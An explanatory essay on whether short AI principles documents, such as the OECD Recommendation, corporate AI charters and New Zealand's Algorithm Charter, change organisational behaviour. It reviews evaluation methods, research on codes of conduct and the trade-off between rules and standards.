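# What short AI principles documents change in the organisations that adopt them

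## What AI principles documents are and what they ask for

An AI principles document is a short text that states general aims for artificial intelligence, such as fairness, transparency or safety, without specifying how to achieve them. Companies, ministries, regulators, professional bodies and campaign groups began publishing such texts in large numbers around 2016, and one tally listed more than a hundred by the end of 2020. Some are under fifty words long, and most are not binding. Governments and large firms now routinely use them to present their AI policy, but people disagree sharply about whether the documents change what those organisations do.

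Three kinds of AI principles documents matter most for understanding what changes in the organisations that adopt them. Governments jointly write principles for themselves and for everyone who builds or uses AI. An AI charter is a principles document that a company writes and adopts for itself. A regulator principle set is one that a regulator or ministry writes for the bodies it oversees.

### Three examples

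The first intergovernmental text was the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) from the OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), a body of 38 countries that compares and co-ordinates economic policy. More than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and academia did the preparatory work in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019, and the OECD Council adopted the Recommendation in May 2019. A month later the leaders of the G20 welcomed a set of principles drawn from it.

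The Recommendation sets out five principles and then makes five recommendations to governments. The principles are inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; respect for law, human rights and democracy, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The recommendations are to invest in AI research, foster data and computing infrastructure for AI, shape a suitable policy environment, prepare workers for change, and co-operate internationally. The principles take up about 570 of the roughly 2,000 words in the operative text.

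Only governments can sign up, and those that formally do so become adherents. But the OECD also calls on all "AI actors" to apply the principles, meaning anyone with an active role in building, deploying or running a system, so they also cover software companies. A Recommendation is a political commitment that the OECD expects adherents to do their best to carry out, but it is not legally binding, unlike OECD Decisions, which bind members. According to the law firm White & Case's *AI Watch*, the Recommendation creates no enforcement powers or penalties, and each adherent decides how to regulate at home. By the 2024 update, 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, had endorsed the principles. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, as the Saudi Gazette reported in *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025).

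The OECD has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it reworded the definition of an AI system to clearly cover generative systems, which produce content such as text and images. In May 2024 it added wording on disinformation, misuse and environmental sustainability, and on people's ability to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm.

Microsoft's AI charter is far shorter. The company's page *Principles and approach* sets out six principles, on fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Each is one sentence, and together they total 47 words. They govern Microsoft's own work and are a voluntary commitment, meaning a public promise that the law does not require. Companies can choose their own headings. Google's *Our AI Principles* has three, "Bold innovation", "Responsible development and deployment" and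 "Collaborative progress, together", on a page of about 600 words.

The UK's AI principles are an example of a set written for regulators. In March 2023 the government published a white paper, a statement of intended policy, with five principles for existing regulators to interpret and apply within their remits: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The principles had little legal force at first. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *An Overview of the UK's New Approach to AI* (2023), regulators would initially use them at their discretion and might later have a statutory duty to have "due regard" to them. Because the principles are addressed to regulators, a bank or hospital encounters them only through its own regulator's guidance, licence conditions or enforcement decisions.

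### One principle, three wordings

Transparency appears in all three examples, and the wordings ask for quite different things.

The OECD's version is about 115 words long and asks AI actors to provide information for four purposes: to give people a general understanding of AI systems, including what the systems can and cannot do; to make people aware that they are dealing with one, including at work; to let those affected by an output understand it, through plain information about the data, factors or logic behind it; and to let those whom a system harms "challenge its output". If a lender's system turns down an applicant and the lender discloses nothing that the applicant could dispute, an observer can say with some confidence that the lender has fallen short on the last of these. But the information need only be "appropriate to the context", and the explanation of factors and logic is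 due only "where feasible and useful", so the lender could argue that an explanation was not feasible.

Microsoft's version reads, in full, "AI systems should be understandable." It doesn't specify to whom or in what respect. A question printed beneath it is about whether people correctly understand what a system can do. If that is what the principle means, a clear description of the product might be enough, and an applicant who wants to know why they were refused has no obvious claim to an explanation.

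The British heading is "Appropriate transparency and explainability", one of five headings that total fifteen words. The white paper explains the headings, but "appropriate" is the most important word because it lets the regulator decide how much transparency and explainability to require. A medicines regulator and a financial regulator could set different requirements and both follow the principle.

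The length of an AI principles document is a poor guide to what it asks for. Google's page is more than ten times as long as Microsoft's six sentences, but it has no transparency principle.

### Why so many appeared, and how far they agree

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of principles or guidelines and found that 88% had appeared after 2016. Jessica Fjeld, who led a similar comparison at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, recalled in the center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020) that in early 2018 a new set seemed to arrive "every other day".

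AI research and the market for its products were growing fast, and the press and academics had turned their attention to lost jobs, biased decisions, malicious use and systems for which nobody was accountable. Governments responded by appointing expert committees, which produced principles documents. Companies had their own reasons to publish principles. Jobin and colleagues note that every issuer had a strong interest in shaping AI ethics to suit its priorities, and they report the suspicion that firms were using soft policy to avoid regulation. Private companies were the largest group of issuers in their collection, with 19 documents, followed by government agencies with 18. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) cites a tally by the AI Ethics Lab in Boston of 117 documents issued between 2015 and 2020, in which companies were also the largest group.

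These totals depend on which documents researchers chose to count. Four researchers whose work appears in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) read more than 4,000 pages by hand and selected 112 English-language documents from 25 countries, published between 2016 and mid-2019. The collection of 84 includes a House of Lords committee report and a long research paper on malicious uses of AI, neither of which is a principles document in the sense used here. The totals are good evidence that the number of these documents surged, but only weak evidence of exactly how much.

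The documents share much of their vocabulary, though no principle appears in all of them. Of the 84, 73 mention transparency or a closely related term, 68 justice or fairness, 60 the avoidance of harm, 60 responsibility and 47 privacy. Sustainability appears in 14 and solidarity in 6. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) shows a similar pattern in a table of about twenty guidelines, 17 of which include fairness.

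AI principles documents agree more on their headings than on the details. Jobin and colleagues found that issuers differed over what a principle means, why it matters, whom it applies to and how to put it into practice. Those who wanted transparency variously called for disclosure of source code, data use, a system's limitations or investments in AI. To achieve it, data protection offices and non-profit groups mostly proposed audits, while private companies mostly proposed technical solutions. On fairness, companies wrote about bias much more readily than about discrimination, the word that tends to appear in statutes. Few documents said which principle should take priority when two conflict, as when a developer needs more personal data to reduce bias but less to protect privacy. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) similarly found a common core of themes,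 but notable differences in how documents interpreted the 47 individual principles within them.

The United States and the United Kingdom produced 34 of the 84 documents, and no African or South American country produced one of its own.

### From the text to what people do

Suppose a bank adopts a charter with a transparency principle and then launches a chat assistant for its customers. A few terms describe what may happen next.

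A rule is a requirement whose content is fixed before anyone acts, such as "tell every customer, at the start of the chat, that a machine is answering". A legal standard is a more general requirement, such as "take reasonable care that customers know what they are dealing with". A court or regulator decides what it requires case by case, when judging what a particular bank did. (Technical standards are different. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is a published specification for managing AI within an organisation.) Most principles are looser still, because they name an aim and often leave out who must do what. Whether to fill that gap with rules or standards depends partly on cost.

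A control is a step in the work that prevents or catches a breach. For the bank, this could be a release check that keeps the assistant offline until the notice appears on screen. An audit is a check against stated criteria, with a recorded finding, by someone other than the team responsible. The bank's internal auditors might sample 500 chats and report how many carried the notice. Decoupling is a lasting gap between what an organisation formally adopts and what its staff do. The bank would have decoupled if its product team removed the notice because customers kept closing the window, but the charter stayed on the website for years.

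For a principle to shape conduct, several things have to happen, roughly in this order:

1. The organisation adopts the text.
2. It gives a person or committee the authority to apply the text, including the authority to delay or refuse a product.
3. Staff turn the principle into written requirements and build controls around them.
4. Someone checks conduct against the requirements.
5. A breach has consequences for whoever committed it.
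6. The principle survives when it is costly, for instance when keeping it means losing a contract or missing a launch.

A company can both write its principles and apply them internally. A regulator's principles must pass through the regulator and then into each firm. The OECD's principles must first pass through a government, so they can stall at more stages, and it is harder to trace a change in a firm's behaviour back to them.

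Organisations do not always take the steps in order. Microsoft set up its Aether Committee of researchers, engineers and policy experts in 2017, and the committee helped to write the principles that the company adopted in 2018. Microsoft later created an Office of Responsible AI to co-ordinate governance, and it now also has a Responsible AI Standard, an internal document that defines requirements for product development. These changes are real progress on the first three steps, but they do not establish how its products behave, because a company can have a committee, an office and a standard and still ship a system that its users do not understand.

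### The two claims

Supporters of short texts argue that they are easy to adapt and to agree on. In *Evolving with innovation*, a post on its AI policy site, the OECD says the non-binding form lets governments fit the principles to national conditions at a manageable pace, and contrasts its approach with more prescriptive ones. There is some evidence for this. When generative AI made the 2019 definition of an AI system look dated, the responsible OECD committee approved a new one on 16 October 2023 and the Council adopted it on 8 November, a pace treaties rarely match. The 2024 revision kept all five principles and edited the wording beneath them, and countries with very different legal systems and politics have endorsed them. Several jurisdictions have since used the OECD's definition in their own laws and guidance.

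Critics answer that the qualities that make a text easy to sign also make it hard to breach. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* records the complaint that AI principles are vague, mostly non-binding and without institutions behind them, so they offer little direction to anyone who has to apply them. For example, it is hard to describe a product that would prove Microsoft had broken its five words on transparency. An organisation also gets credit for publishing principles before it has to spend money on controls or give up a launch. It may then settle into box-ticking, producing records of compliance without the conduct those records are meant to show. On this view, the count of 47 signatories proves little, because the comparisons of guidelines found that issuers can use the same word to mean different things.

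Neither camp thinks the text is sufficient. The OECD post concedes that "the Principles alone cannot shape trustworthy AI", and points readers to the OECD's tools and policy database and to the laws that adherents will write. The camps disagree about how the text affects these later steps. A published charter may help an engineer win a budget for testing, or help a lobbyist, even one at the same company, persuade a minister that no law is needed.

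## How to test whether a document changed behaviour

Nobody can observe the same organisation both with and without a principles document over the same period. A bank that adopted a transparency charter last year may label its chat assistant more reliably today, but it might have done so anyway because a regulator wrote to it, a newspaper embarrassed it or a new head of product cared about labelling. Attributing the change to the charter means showing that it would not have happened otherwise.

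### From a claim to a test

An evaluator has to start with conduct that an outsider could observe. To test for transparency, for example, a bank's auditors can count the share of chats in which the customer saw a notice about AI use. Choosing the measure before adoption helps, because an organisation that looks for signs of success afterwards can nearly always find a figure that went up.

The evaluator then needs a baseline from before adoption, preferably several readings over a year or two. A company may write its charter just after something has gone badly wrong, and the year after an unusually bad one is often better with or without a charter. A single reading from the worst month would therefore make almost any charter look effective.

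The next step is to compare the bank with similar banks that have no charter. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of the bank's chats carried the notice before the charter and 85% a year later, while the share at the other banks rose from 58% to 78%. The bank gained 25 points and the others 20, so the estimated effect of the charter is 5 points. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It assumes that without the charter, the share would have changed by the same amount in both groups, and the earlier readings are a partial check on that. If each of the four percentages comes from a sample of 500 chats, the margin of error on the 5-point difference is about 8 points either way, so the auditors could not tell the effect from zero.

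Other causes could still explain the change. A new law that requires the notice will increase its use at every bank in the country, so the comparison banks must be under the same law. A scandal is harder to deal with because it can prompt both the charter and the tightening, and the useful comparison is with banks that had a similar scandal but wrote no charter. After a hiring drive, the evaluator can check whether teams that gained no new staff also improved. Records help in all these cases. If the work order for the release check cites the charter, or if minutes show that a product manager lost an argument because of it, the charter probably contributed to the change. If engineers built the check six months before anybody drafted the charter, the charter did not cause it.

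### Which outcomes count for most

People who say a document "had an effect" can mean different things. The table ranks five kinds of outcome from weakest to strongest evidence that conduct changed, using the bank's transparency principle as the example.

| Outcome | At the bank | Why a gain can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Staff can name the principle | A slide deck and a quiz can produce it |
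| New posts and committees | A responsible AI lead attends launch meetings | The lead may have no power to stop a launch |
| Controls in use | The check for the notice runs before every release | Staff may waive it whenever it fails |
| Decisions changed | The bank delays an assistant that fails the check | The bank may have had other reasons for delay |
| Harm reduced | Fewer customers come to harm because they took the assistant for a person | Complaints may fall because complaining got harder |

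Stronger outcomes are harder to attribute to a document. A charter can raise awareness within a week, with little else affecting the result, but customer harm also depends on the product, the customers and the economy. An evaluator therefore needs at least one measure from the middle of the table, which covers controls and decisions, and shouldn't rely on the top row just because it is easy to fill in.

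A document can appear to succeed or fail depending on which outcome a company measures. *Ethical codes of conduct and organizational context*, a survey of 613 American management accountants, found that those in organisations with a corporate code of ethics perceived less wrongdoing but were no more willing to report the wrongdoing they did see.

It is possible to measure harm. *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) describes a study of a new code of conduct at Schiphol Airport in the Netherlands. Researchers used the airport's own damage register and found that damage to company vehicles had fallen by 25% six months after the airport introduced the code. This is a concrete outcome with a proper baseline, but Kaptein and Schwartz mention no comparison airport, and enthusiasm after the launch could explain some of the fall over such a short period.

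### Adopters differ before they adopt

Choosing the comparison group is the step most likely to go wrong when testing the effect of AI principles, because the firms that publish them were already unusual. Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, listed 8,734 firms that held an AI patent or had posted at least five AI job adverts in 2019. Six research assistants searched the web for each firm's principles, accepted only English texts on official company sites, and used archived pages to date them. They found principles at 125 firms, about 1.4% of the list.

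Ahmed and Jia then ran regressions on 496 firms and found that demand for AI scientists predicted adoption. They measured demand by adverts over the previous three years for AI jobs that required a PhD, and each one-unit rise on their logarithmic scale went with 22% higher odds of having principles. In a group where 5% of firms have principles, 22% higher odds would mean a share of about 6%. The link held for deep learning specialists, the scarcest group, but disappeared for other AI scientists. The number of AI patents a firm had filed made no detectable difference.

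Ahmed and Jia think firms make public commitments to responsible AI because deep learning researchers have bargaining power. These researchers are hard to replace and many of them care about responsible AI, so firms that need them offer a public commitment along with the salary. Ahmed and Jia acknowledge another possible explanation, that firms doing a lot of AI research may simply notice its dangers earlier. They reply that research activity stopped being a significant predictor once they included the demand for deep learning talent. That is some evidence for their account, but the data are still correlations.

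Suppose firms with AI principles test their models for bias more often than firms without them. Firms with principles also tend to have more AI researchers and closer ties to universities, and those researchers might run the tests even if their firm had no principles. A simple comparison of the two groups could therefore overstate the document's effect.

Selection can also make a document look useless. Kaptein and Schwartz point out that companies facing legal action have more reason to write a code, so companies with codes may show more violations than companies without, even if every code helps a little. An evaluator can reduce both problems by matching adopters with firms that were similar in size, hiring and research before adoption, or by comparing departments of one company that receive the charter at different times.

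### An experiment with a code of ethics

Random assignment removes self-selection because chance decides who gets the document. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) ran a randomised experiment in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* The code, published by the Association for Computing Machinery, covers computing in general, not just AI, but it is meant to guide decisions in much the same way as an AI charter.

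The researchers wrote 15 short scenarios based on ethics questions from a website where programmers ask each other for advice, and added six from an earlier experiment on business students. Nine graduate students tried out all 21, and the researchers kept 11, favouring those on which the students had disagreed. Each scenario offered two courses of action and an "unsure" option. In one, a developer who wants to keep working in the evening can copy the data to a personal drive and take it home, or stay late at the office.

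The participants were 63 third-year software engineering students, who earned extra course credit, and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience, whom a survey company recruited for a fee. All of them imagined that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. They told the control group (34 students and 56 professionals) that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the other group (29 students and 49 professionals) that the backbone was the ACM code, showed them a brief version and linked to the full text.

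The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any of the 11 scenarios, for students or professionals. McNamara and colleagues tracked whether the students opened the full code or spent at least thirty seconds on the background page, and the result was the same without the two who did neither. One scenario was modelled on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made cars run cleanly only during official tests. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had the code (43%) said they would write the test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 who didn't have it (38%). The group with the code did worse, but the gap is well within chance.

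How large an effect could the experiment have detected? Researchers conventionally want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. For two groups, the smallest difference that meets those terms is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/56 + 1/49) ≈ 0.55 standard deviations

where 1.96 reflects the false-alarm threshold, 0.84 the 80% chance, and the fractions the two groups of professionals. For the smaller groups of students it is about 0.71. In the emissions scenario, the code would have had to cut the share of professionals willing to cheat from 38% to about 14%. McNamara and colleagues also corrected for running 11 tests, which is good practice but raises the bar further, to about 0.7 standard deviations if the code affected only one scenario. An effect of 0.2, which researchers usually call small, would need about 400 people in each group. Combining each person's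 11 answers into one score might have given a more sensitive test than taking the scenarios one at a time.

So the result makes it unlikely that showing developers a code produces a large, immediate shift in what they say they would do, though a modest shift is still possible. The design also limits what we can conclude. The control group had heard that ethics was central to the company, and a code might have a larger effect when compared with no mention of ethics at all. At least 39 of the 105 professionals already knew that the ACM had a code, and some of them were presumably in the control group. Participants also reported only what they would do at an invented employer, where nobody would lose a bonus or a job.

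The experiment also left out most of the ways a charter is supposed to work, since nobody set up a committee, wrote a release check or punished a breach. The headline of NC State's 2018 press release, *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers*, is therefore too strong. The paper reports only that the experiment produced no evidence of an influence.

In a side finding, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal after the questionnaire. None of them had agreed to write the cheating software, whereas some of the other students had (p = 0.013). The researchers suggest that well-known cases may influence developers where a code does not. This is worth following up, but the comparison was not randomised, and students who remember the scandal may already have cared more about such issues. Only one professional mentioned it, so the experiment can't show whether the pattern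 holds among working developers.

### What research on business codes found

Companies had written general codes of conduct for decades before they wrote AI charters, so research on those codes offers a rough base rate for whether a new charter will work. Kaptein and Schwartz found 79 empirical studies of whether business codes work. Of these, 35% found that the code was effective, 16% found a weak positive relationship, 33% found no significant relationship, and 14% had mixed results. One study found that codes could be counterproductive.

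These shares are not the odds that a given code will work. A study that finds no significant relationship may have been too small to detect one, as the ACM experiment was for any modest effect, and a tally gives it the same weight as a survey of hundreds of companies. The studies also defined codes and success differently, with some looking for less fraud and others for a better reputation.

Questionnaires generally gave more favourable results than other methods, and 61% of the studies asked people for their perceptions of practice. In one survey, 91% of managers were satisfied with their own company's code. Only four of the 79 studies used more or less objective data, such as lawsuits or share prices. One of the most elaborate of these, Mathews's analysis of 485 American manufacturers, found that codes had a slight but not significant effect on illegal behaviour. Only three studies, including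 the one at Schiphol, followed organisations over time. Kaptein and Schwartz concluded that researchers should measure conduct in several companies before and after a code is introduced, which is close to the procedure above.

Two older studies suggest that employees' decisions depend more on their boss than on a written code. In 1979 Hegarty and Sims had 165 business students decide whether to pay kickbacks in a simulated marketing job. Students who had received a letter from the company president supporting ethical conduct behaved better than students whose letter didn't mention ethics. In 1982 Ford and colleagues asked people to imagine that their manager wanted them to sign a report with a false profit figure. Some learned that the company's code protected employees who told the manager's superior the truth, but this changed the decisions by only 3%.

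Kaptein (2009), in *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents*, tested this more directly by considering whether a company had a code, what the code contained, how often and how well the company communicated it, and whether senior and local managers built it into daily work. In the published version, *Toward Effective Codes* (2011), these factors together explained 32% of the variation in observed unethical behaviour, and having a code explained very little. These are associations, and decent managers may both take a code seriously and see less misconduct, with or without one. But the result fits the mixed record, because researchers who record only whether a company has a code group together codes that managers use and codes they ignore.

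Later work has not settled the matter. Helin, Babri and Davidson reviewed research from 2005 to 2016 in *An Updated Inquiry into the Study of Corporate Codes of Ethics*. They found that the content of codes was still mostly self-defensive, that codes alone did not adequately protect workers' rights, and that people generally viewed codes favourably although the outcomes were both good and bad. A sensible starting assumption is that a new AI charter will have a small effect, which will depend heavily on what managers do with the charter.

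### Research inside companies that build AI

The largest body of evidence on AI itself comes from people who work in the industry. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026) reviewed 161 studies of responsible AI work, which covers fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and related aims. The team included peer-reviewed papers published between 2018 and August 2025 that gathered evidence from industry practitioners, for example through interviews, surveys or workshops. They excluded papers that only presented a tool, studies confined to the public sector or academia, and work on software in general. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched academic databases, and followed citations until they found nothing new. All nine authors had written papers that met the criteria, and five work at Microsoft Research.

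The field grew from two papers in 2019 to 49 in 2024, but it relies heavily on what people say. Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three observed people at work through contextual inquiry, and only two ran controlled experiments. The earliest papers in the review date from 2019, so those two don't include the 2018 ACM experiment. That leaves very little later experimental evidence to confirm or overturn its result.

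The interviews show a clear trend towards more formal practices, and fairness testing is the best example. In the early studies, many practitioners had never tested a model for biased results. Those who had tested one usually did so because of a public incident or their own conviction, and in one study developers discovered possible bias "by happenstance". Some said their employers had told them to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities". After 2023, practitioners described in-house testing procedures, dedicated pipelines and earlier checks on training data, and for some developers testing had become a habit. Documentation changed in a similar way, and for some staff it now counts towards their performance targets. Companies also turned voluntary guidelines into compulsory checklists and internal audits.

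On the ranking above, this is evidence of new posts and of controls in use, which is more than awareness. It is much weaker evidence that companies made different decisions or that people came to less harm. Part of the trend may also come from who was available to interview. Companies have created specialist jobs in responsible AI, and a researcher who interviews a fairness specialist in 2025 will hear about more routine testing than one who interviewed a general developer in 2019, even if general developers have changed little. Interviewing the same people twice gives a sounder comparison. Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they perceived a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, but this is a measure of awareness, not behaviour.

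Attributing the trend to charters is harder still, because so much else happened in those years. Many European practitioners traced their familiarity with these ideas, especially privacy, to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Staff in several studies used the prospect of the EU's AI Act to persuade managers to spend money, and some teams invested in explaining their models once customers asked for it. Deng and colleagues conclude that expected regulation can change what companies do even before anyone enforces it. Australian practitioners also said that their government's AI Ethics Principles had shaped their awareness, and some practitioners elsewhere first took the subject seriously when their own company introduced a policy. But when people in these accounts credit a document, they mostly credit it with raising awareness.

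The barriers to responsible AI work have changed less than the job titles. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners, including some whose job is responsible AI, lack the expertise or training to do it well. Some apply every fairness metric in a software toolkit without knowing what the metrics mean. More than 120 papers also report that companies give this work lower priority than building and launching products, and startups find it hardest to prioritise. In regulated fields such as finance and healthcare, organisations often formally required fairness testing without assigning anyone who knew how to do it, which is close to decoupling.

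More than 100 papers report that practitioners find the wording of these documents too abstract to use when they build a model. Studies from 2024 and 2025 report the same problem as the earliest ones. Bughin surveyed more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe and found that companies were still struggling to apply the guidelines that large technology firms had published, largely because those guidelines did not correspond to any particular stage of development.

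## Choosing between a short text and detailed duties

When practitioners find principles too abstract to use, organisations can write more detailed duties, but these cost money and have to be kept current. Legal scholars debated this trade-off long before anyone wrote AI principles. New Zealand, Canada and the United States have since made different choices about their own governments' use of AI, and their records are a rough test of the scholars' theories.

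### What it costs to be specific

Louis Kaplow, an American scholar of law and economics, set out the cost argument in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). The work of deciding what the law requires is done in advance for a rule and case by case for a legal standard, and his argument starts from that difference. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard.

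A rule takes more work to write, because the drafters have to research the answers and agree on them. A standard takes more work each time someone uses it. Drivers have to guess what a court would think, companies may pay a lawyer to guess for them, and the court has to settle the questions that the drafters left open. The choice depends largely on how often the same question will come up. Settling it in a rule saves a lot of repeated effort if thousands of people face it, but is probably a waste of the drafters' time if it may never arise.

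Suppose a ministry wants its agencies to explain automated decisions to the people affected. It could fix the contents of the explanation letter. With invented figures, that costs 100 units to research and write, and then 1 unit each time an agency applies it to a system. Or the ministry could require "an adequate explanation", which costs 20 to write and 3 per use, because each agency has to work out what is adequate. After n uses the totals are:

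rule: 100 + n

standard: 20 + 3n

The two are equal when n = 40, and beyond that the rule is cheaper.

| Uses | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 50 |
| 40 | 140 | 140 |
| 100 | 200 | 320 |

This calculation assumes that the rule stays useful, which is doubtful for AI. Suppose the technology changes so fast that the ministry has to rewrite the rule after every 30 uses, while the standard stays unchanged. After 90 uses, the ministry and its agencies will have spent 390 on three versions of the rule, compared with 290 on the standard. If the first version had lasted, they would have spent only 190 on the rule. Once the standard exists, a new version of the rule saves money only if it lasts more than 50 uses.

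The ministry pays to write the text, but the agencies pay to apply it. Over 100 uses, the standard costs the government 120 units more than the rule, yet the ministry pays only 20 instead of 100. That gives any issuer a reason to publish something short, even when a rule would be cheaper overall. Unless somebody checks, an agency can also save all 3 units by ignoring the standard.

Kaplow also pointed out that standards can become rules through precedent. If the first agency to settle on an adequate letter publishes it and the others copy it, the others need little more work than they would have under a rule. But this works only if agencies can see one another's letters.

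### When more detail brings less certainty

The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite argued in *Rules and Principles: A Theory of Legal Certainty* (2002) that broad principles can lead to more consistent decisions than detailed rules in complex, changing fields where a lot of money is at stake. He accepted that rules give more certainty when the conduct is simple, stable and doesn't involve large sums.

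One of Braithwaite's reasons for preferring binding principles comes from tax. Detailed rules leave gaps, and well-paid advisers look for them. Legislators write another rule to close each gap, and each new rule gives the advisers more text they can use to argue that their scheme is allowed. Another reason is that inspectors cannot keep hundreds of requirements in mind, so they concentrate on the ones they happen to care about. In his study of nursing home inspections, Australian inspectors, who worked through 31 broad requirements, gave more consistent ratings than American inspectors, who worked through hundreds of specific ones. He preferred to make the principles binding and add rules as non-binding illustrations, so that a clever reading of a rule cannot defeat the principle behind it.

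The Australian inspectors visited the homes and talked through their ratings, which gave them a chance to develop a common view of what each standard meant. Julia Black, a British legal scholar who studied financial regulation, considered this kind of relationship essential to regulating by principles. Her *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008) distinguishes having principles in a rulebook from regulating by them in practice. A regulator can adopt a dozen broad principles and then issue so much guidance that firms are back to following rules. Black also described how the approach can undermine itself. Principles are supposed to give firms freedom, but a firm that fears punishment for guessing wrong may become overly cautious or ask for detailed instructions. The regulator has to enforce the principles if firms are to take them seriously, but firms will stop trusting it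 if it punishes them under interpretations they could not have foreseen.

A short text should therefore work well where cases vary and the technology changes quickly, provided that somebody interprets the text and the people applying it can compare their experiences. Governments' own use of AI involves both varied cases and fast-changing technology.

### New Zealand's Algorithm Charter

Stats NZ, the national statistics agency, launched the Algorithm Charter in July 2020. The text, on data.govt.nz's *Algorithm charter for Aotearoa New Zealand*, commits the agencies that sign it to six things:

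- explaining clearly how algorithms inform decisions
- embedding a Māori perspective, consistent with the Treaty of Waitangi
- consulting the people affected
- making sure that data is fit for purpose, and managing bias
- having algorithms regularly peer reviewed for unintended consequences
- keeping human oversight, including a way to challenge decisions

Signing the charter is voluntary. The charter deliberately doesn't define an algorithm, on the reasonable grounds that a simple one can do as much harm as a complex one. Each agency rates the risk of its own algorithms using a matrix of likelihood and impact, and the rating determines how the charter applies, so the agency decides how far its own commitments extend.

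The consultancy Taylor Fry independently reviewed the charter after its first year, and Stats NZ published the findings on data.govt.nz as the *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* (2021). By then there were 27 signatories, including more than half of all government departments. The reviewers interviewed 25 agencies and experts, sent questionnaires to others and read internal documents. They found that most signatories had changed something at least partly because of the charter. Agencies had set up ethics committees and review boards, written risk policies, hired staff and listed their algorithms. Some had chosen a simpler, less accurate model over a complex one so that staff could oversee it properly, which is stronger evidence than a new committee because it shows a changed decision.

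The reviewers could not always tell whether a change would have happened without the charter, because several other frameworks for handling data had appeared at about the same time. They were most confident about the lists of algorithms that some agencies had put online, and thought most of these would not exist without the charter. Even this finding relies largely on reports from agencies that had chosen to sign, and the terms of reference excluded any evaluation of outcomes.

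The weaknesses they found largely match what Kaplow's argument would predict. Some agencies had hundreds of processes and had to decide, one by one, whether each counted as an algorithm. Many did not know what would count as compliance, and most had worked it out alone, so good answers did not spread. Different agencies kept asking the small group of Māori data experts for advice, often unpaid. Stats NZ had no formal role in overseeing compliance, and no other body had a clear one, so agencies had nobody to ask for a ruling and the public had nowhere obvious to complain. Because each agency scored itself, some thought the risk matrix was too easy to "game" and suspected that a colleague elsewhere had underrated an important algorithm.

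No agency complained that the charter was stifling innovation, but few had yet applied the commitments to particular algorithms, and most of the burden comes from doing so. One sophisticated user of algorithms had refused to sign because it feared the workload. The reviewers thought it might have misread some commitments and overestimated the effort, in which case the vague wording had put off an agency well placed to comply. They still advised against defining an algorithm, because a definition might accidentally exclude something, and recommended more guidance and examples instead, an approach Braithwaite would probably have supported.

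Progress since then has been slow. The government included support for the charter in its 2022–2024 action plan for the Open Government Partnership, an international scheme for transparency promises. Open Government Partnership's *Transparency and Accountability of Government Algorithm Use* rates the ambition of this commitment as low and its early results as moderate. In December 2023 the government released a toolkit with a test of whether a system falls under the charter and a template for an impact assessment, which sets out who could be harmed and how. According to a critique on the personal site johnielb, no agency had published a completed assessment two years later, and agencies that brought in AI tools had done only privacy assessments.

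The same critique sorts the review's recommendations into seven groups. Agencies had completed two groups, two more had advanced mainly through work elsewhere, and three showed no public sign of progress. In December 2025 its author searched every signatory's website and found only one agency-wide stocktake, at the Ministry of Justice. The search may have missed some documents, and agencies do release some assessments in response to official information requests. But signatories promised openness, and documents that even a determined reader cannot find do little to provide it.

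Agencies have been better at staying signed up to the charter than at keeping up the work behind it. The list of signatories on data.govt.nz has grown to 29 agencies, but a note on the same page, which Stats NZ last reviewed in June 2023, still describes the agency as "now commencing" work on the 2021 findings. Because the charter asks for so little proof, ministers have little reason to leave it and agencies have little reason to do more than sign. The government has promised a central AI register by 2027.

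### Canada's tiered duties

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, binds federal departments. Before a department uses a system to make or support an administrative decision about someone, its officials must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The score places the system on one of four levels, ranging from brief and reversible effects to irreversible ones, and the duties increase with the level. The system may decide without direct human involvement on the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision on the upper two.

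The directive also makes several of New Zealand's commitments specific enough for an official to act on. Both texts require an explanation of decisions and some peer review, but as the critique on johnielb points out, only the Canadian one describes what a sufficient explanation contains, which levels need peer review and who is qualified to do it. New Zealand does ask for things that Canada generally doesn't, such as a Māori perspective in the design of algorithms and active engagement with affected communities. Drafters of detailed duties tend to leave out things they can't specify, which a short text can at least mention.

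To keep its directive current, Canada has also completed four reviews, two of them since ChatGPT appeared, and issued separate guidance on generative AI. This work corresponds to the rewriting costs in the hypothetical calculation above, which can make a rule more expensive than a standard. A government with many similar decisions to automate can spread these costs over more uses.

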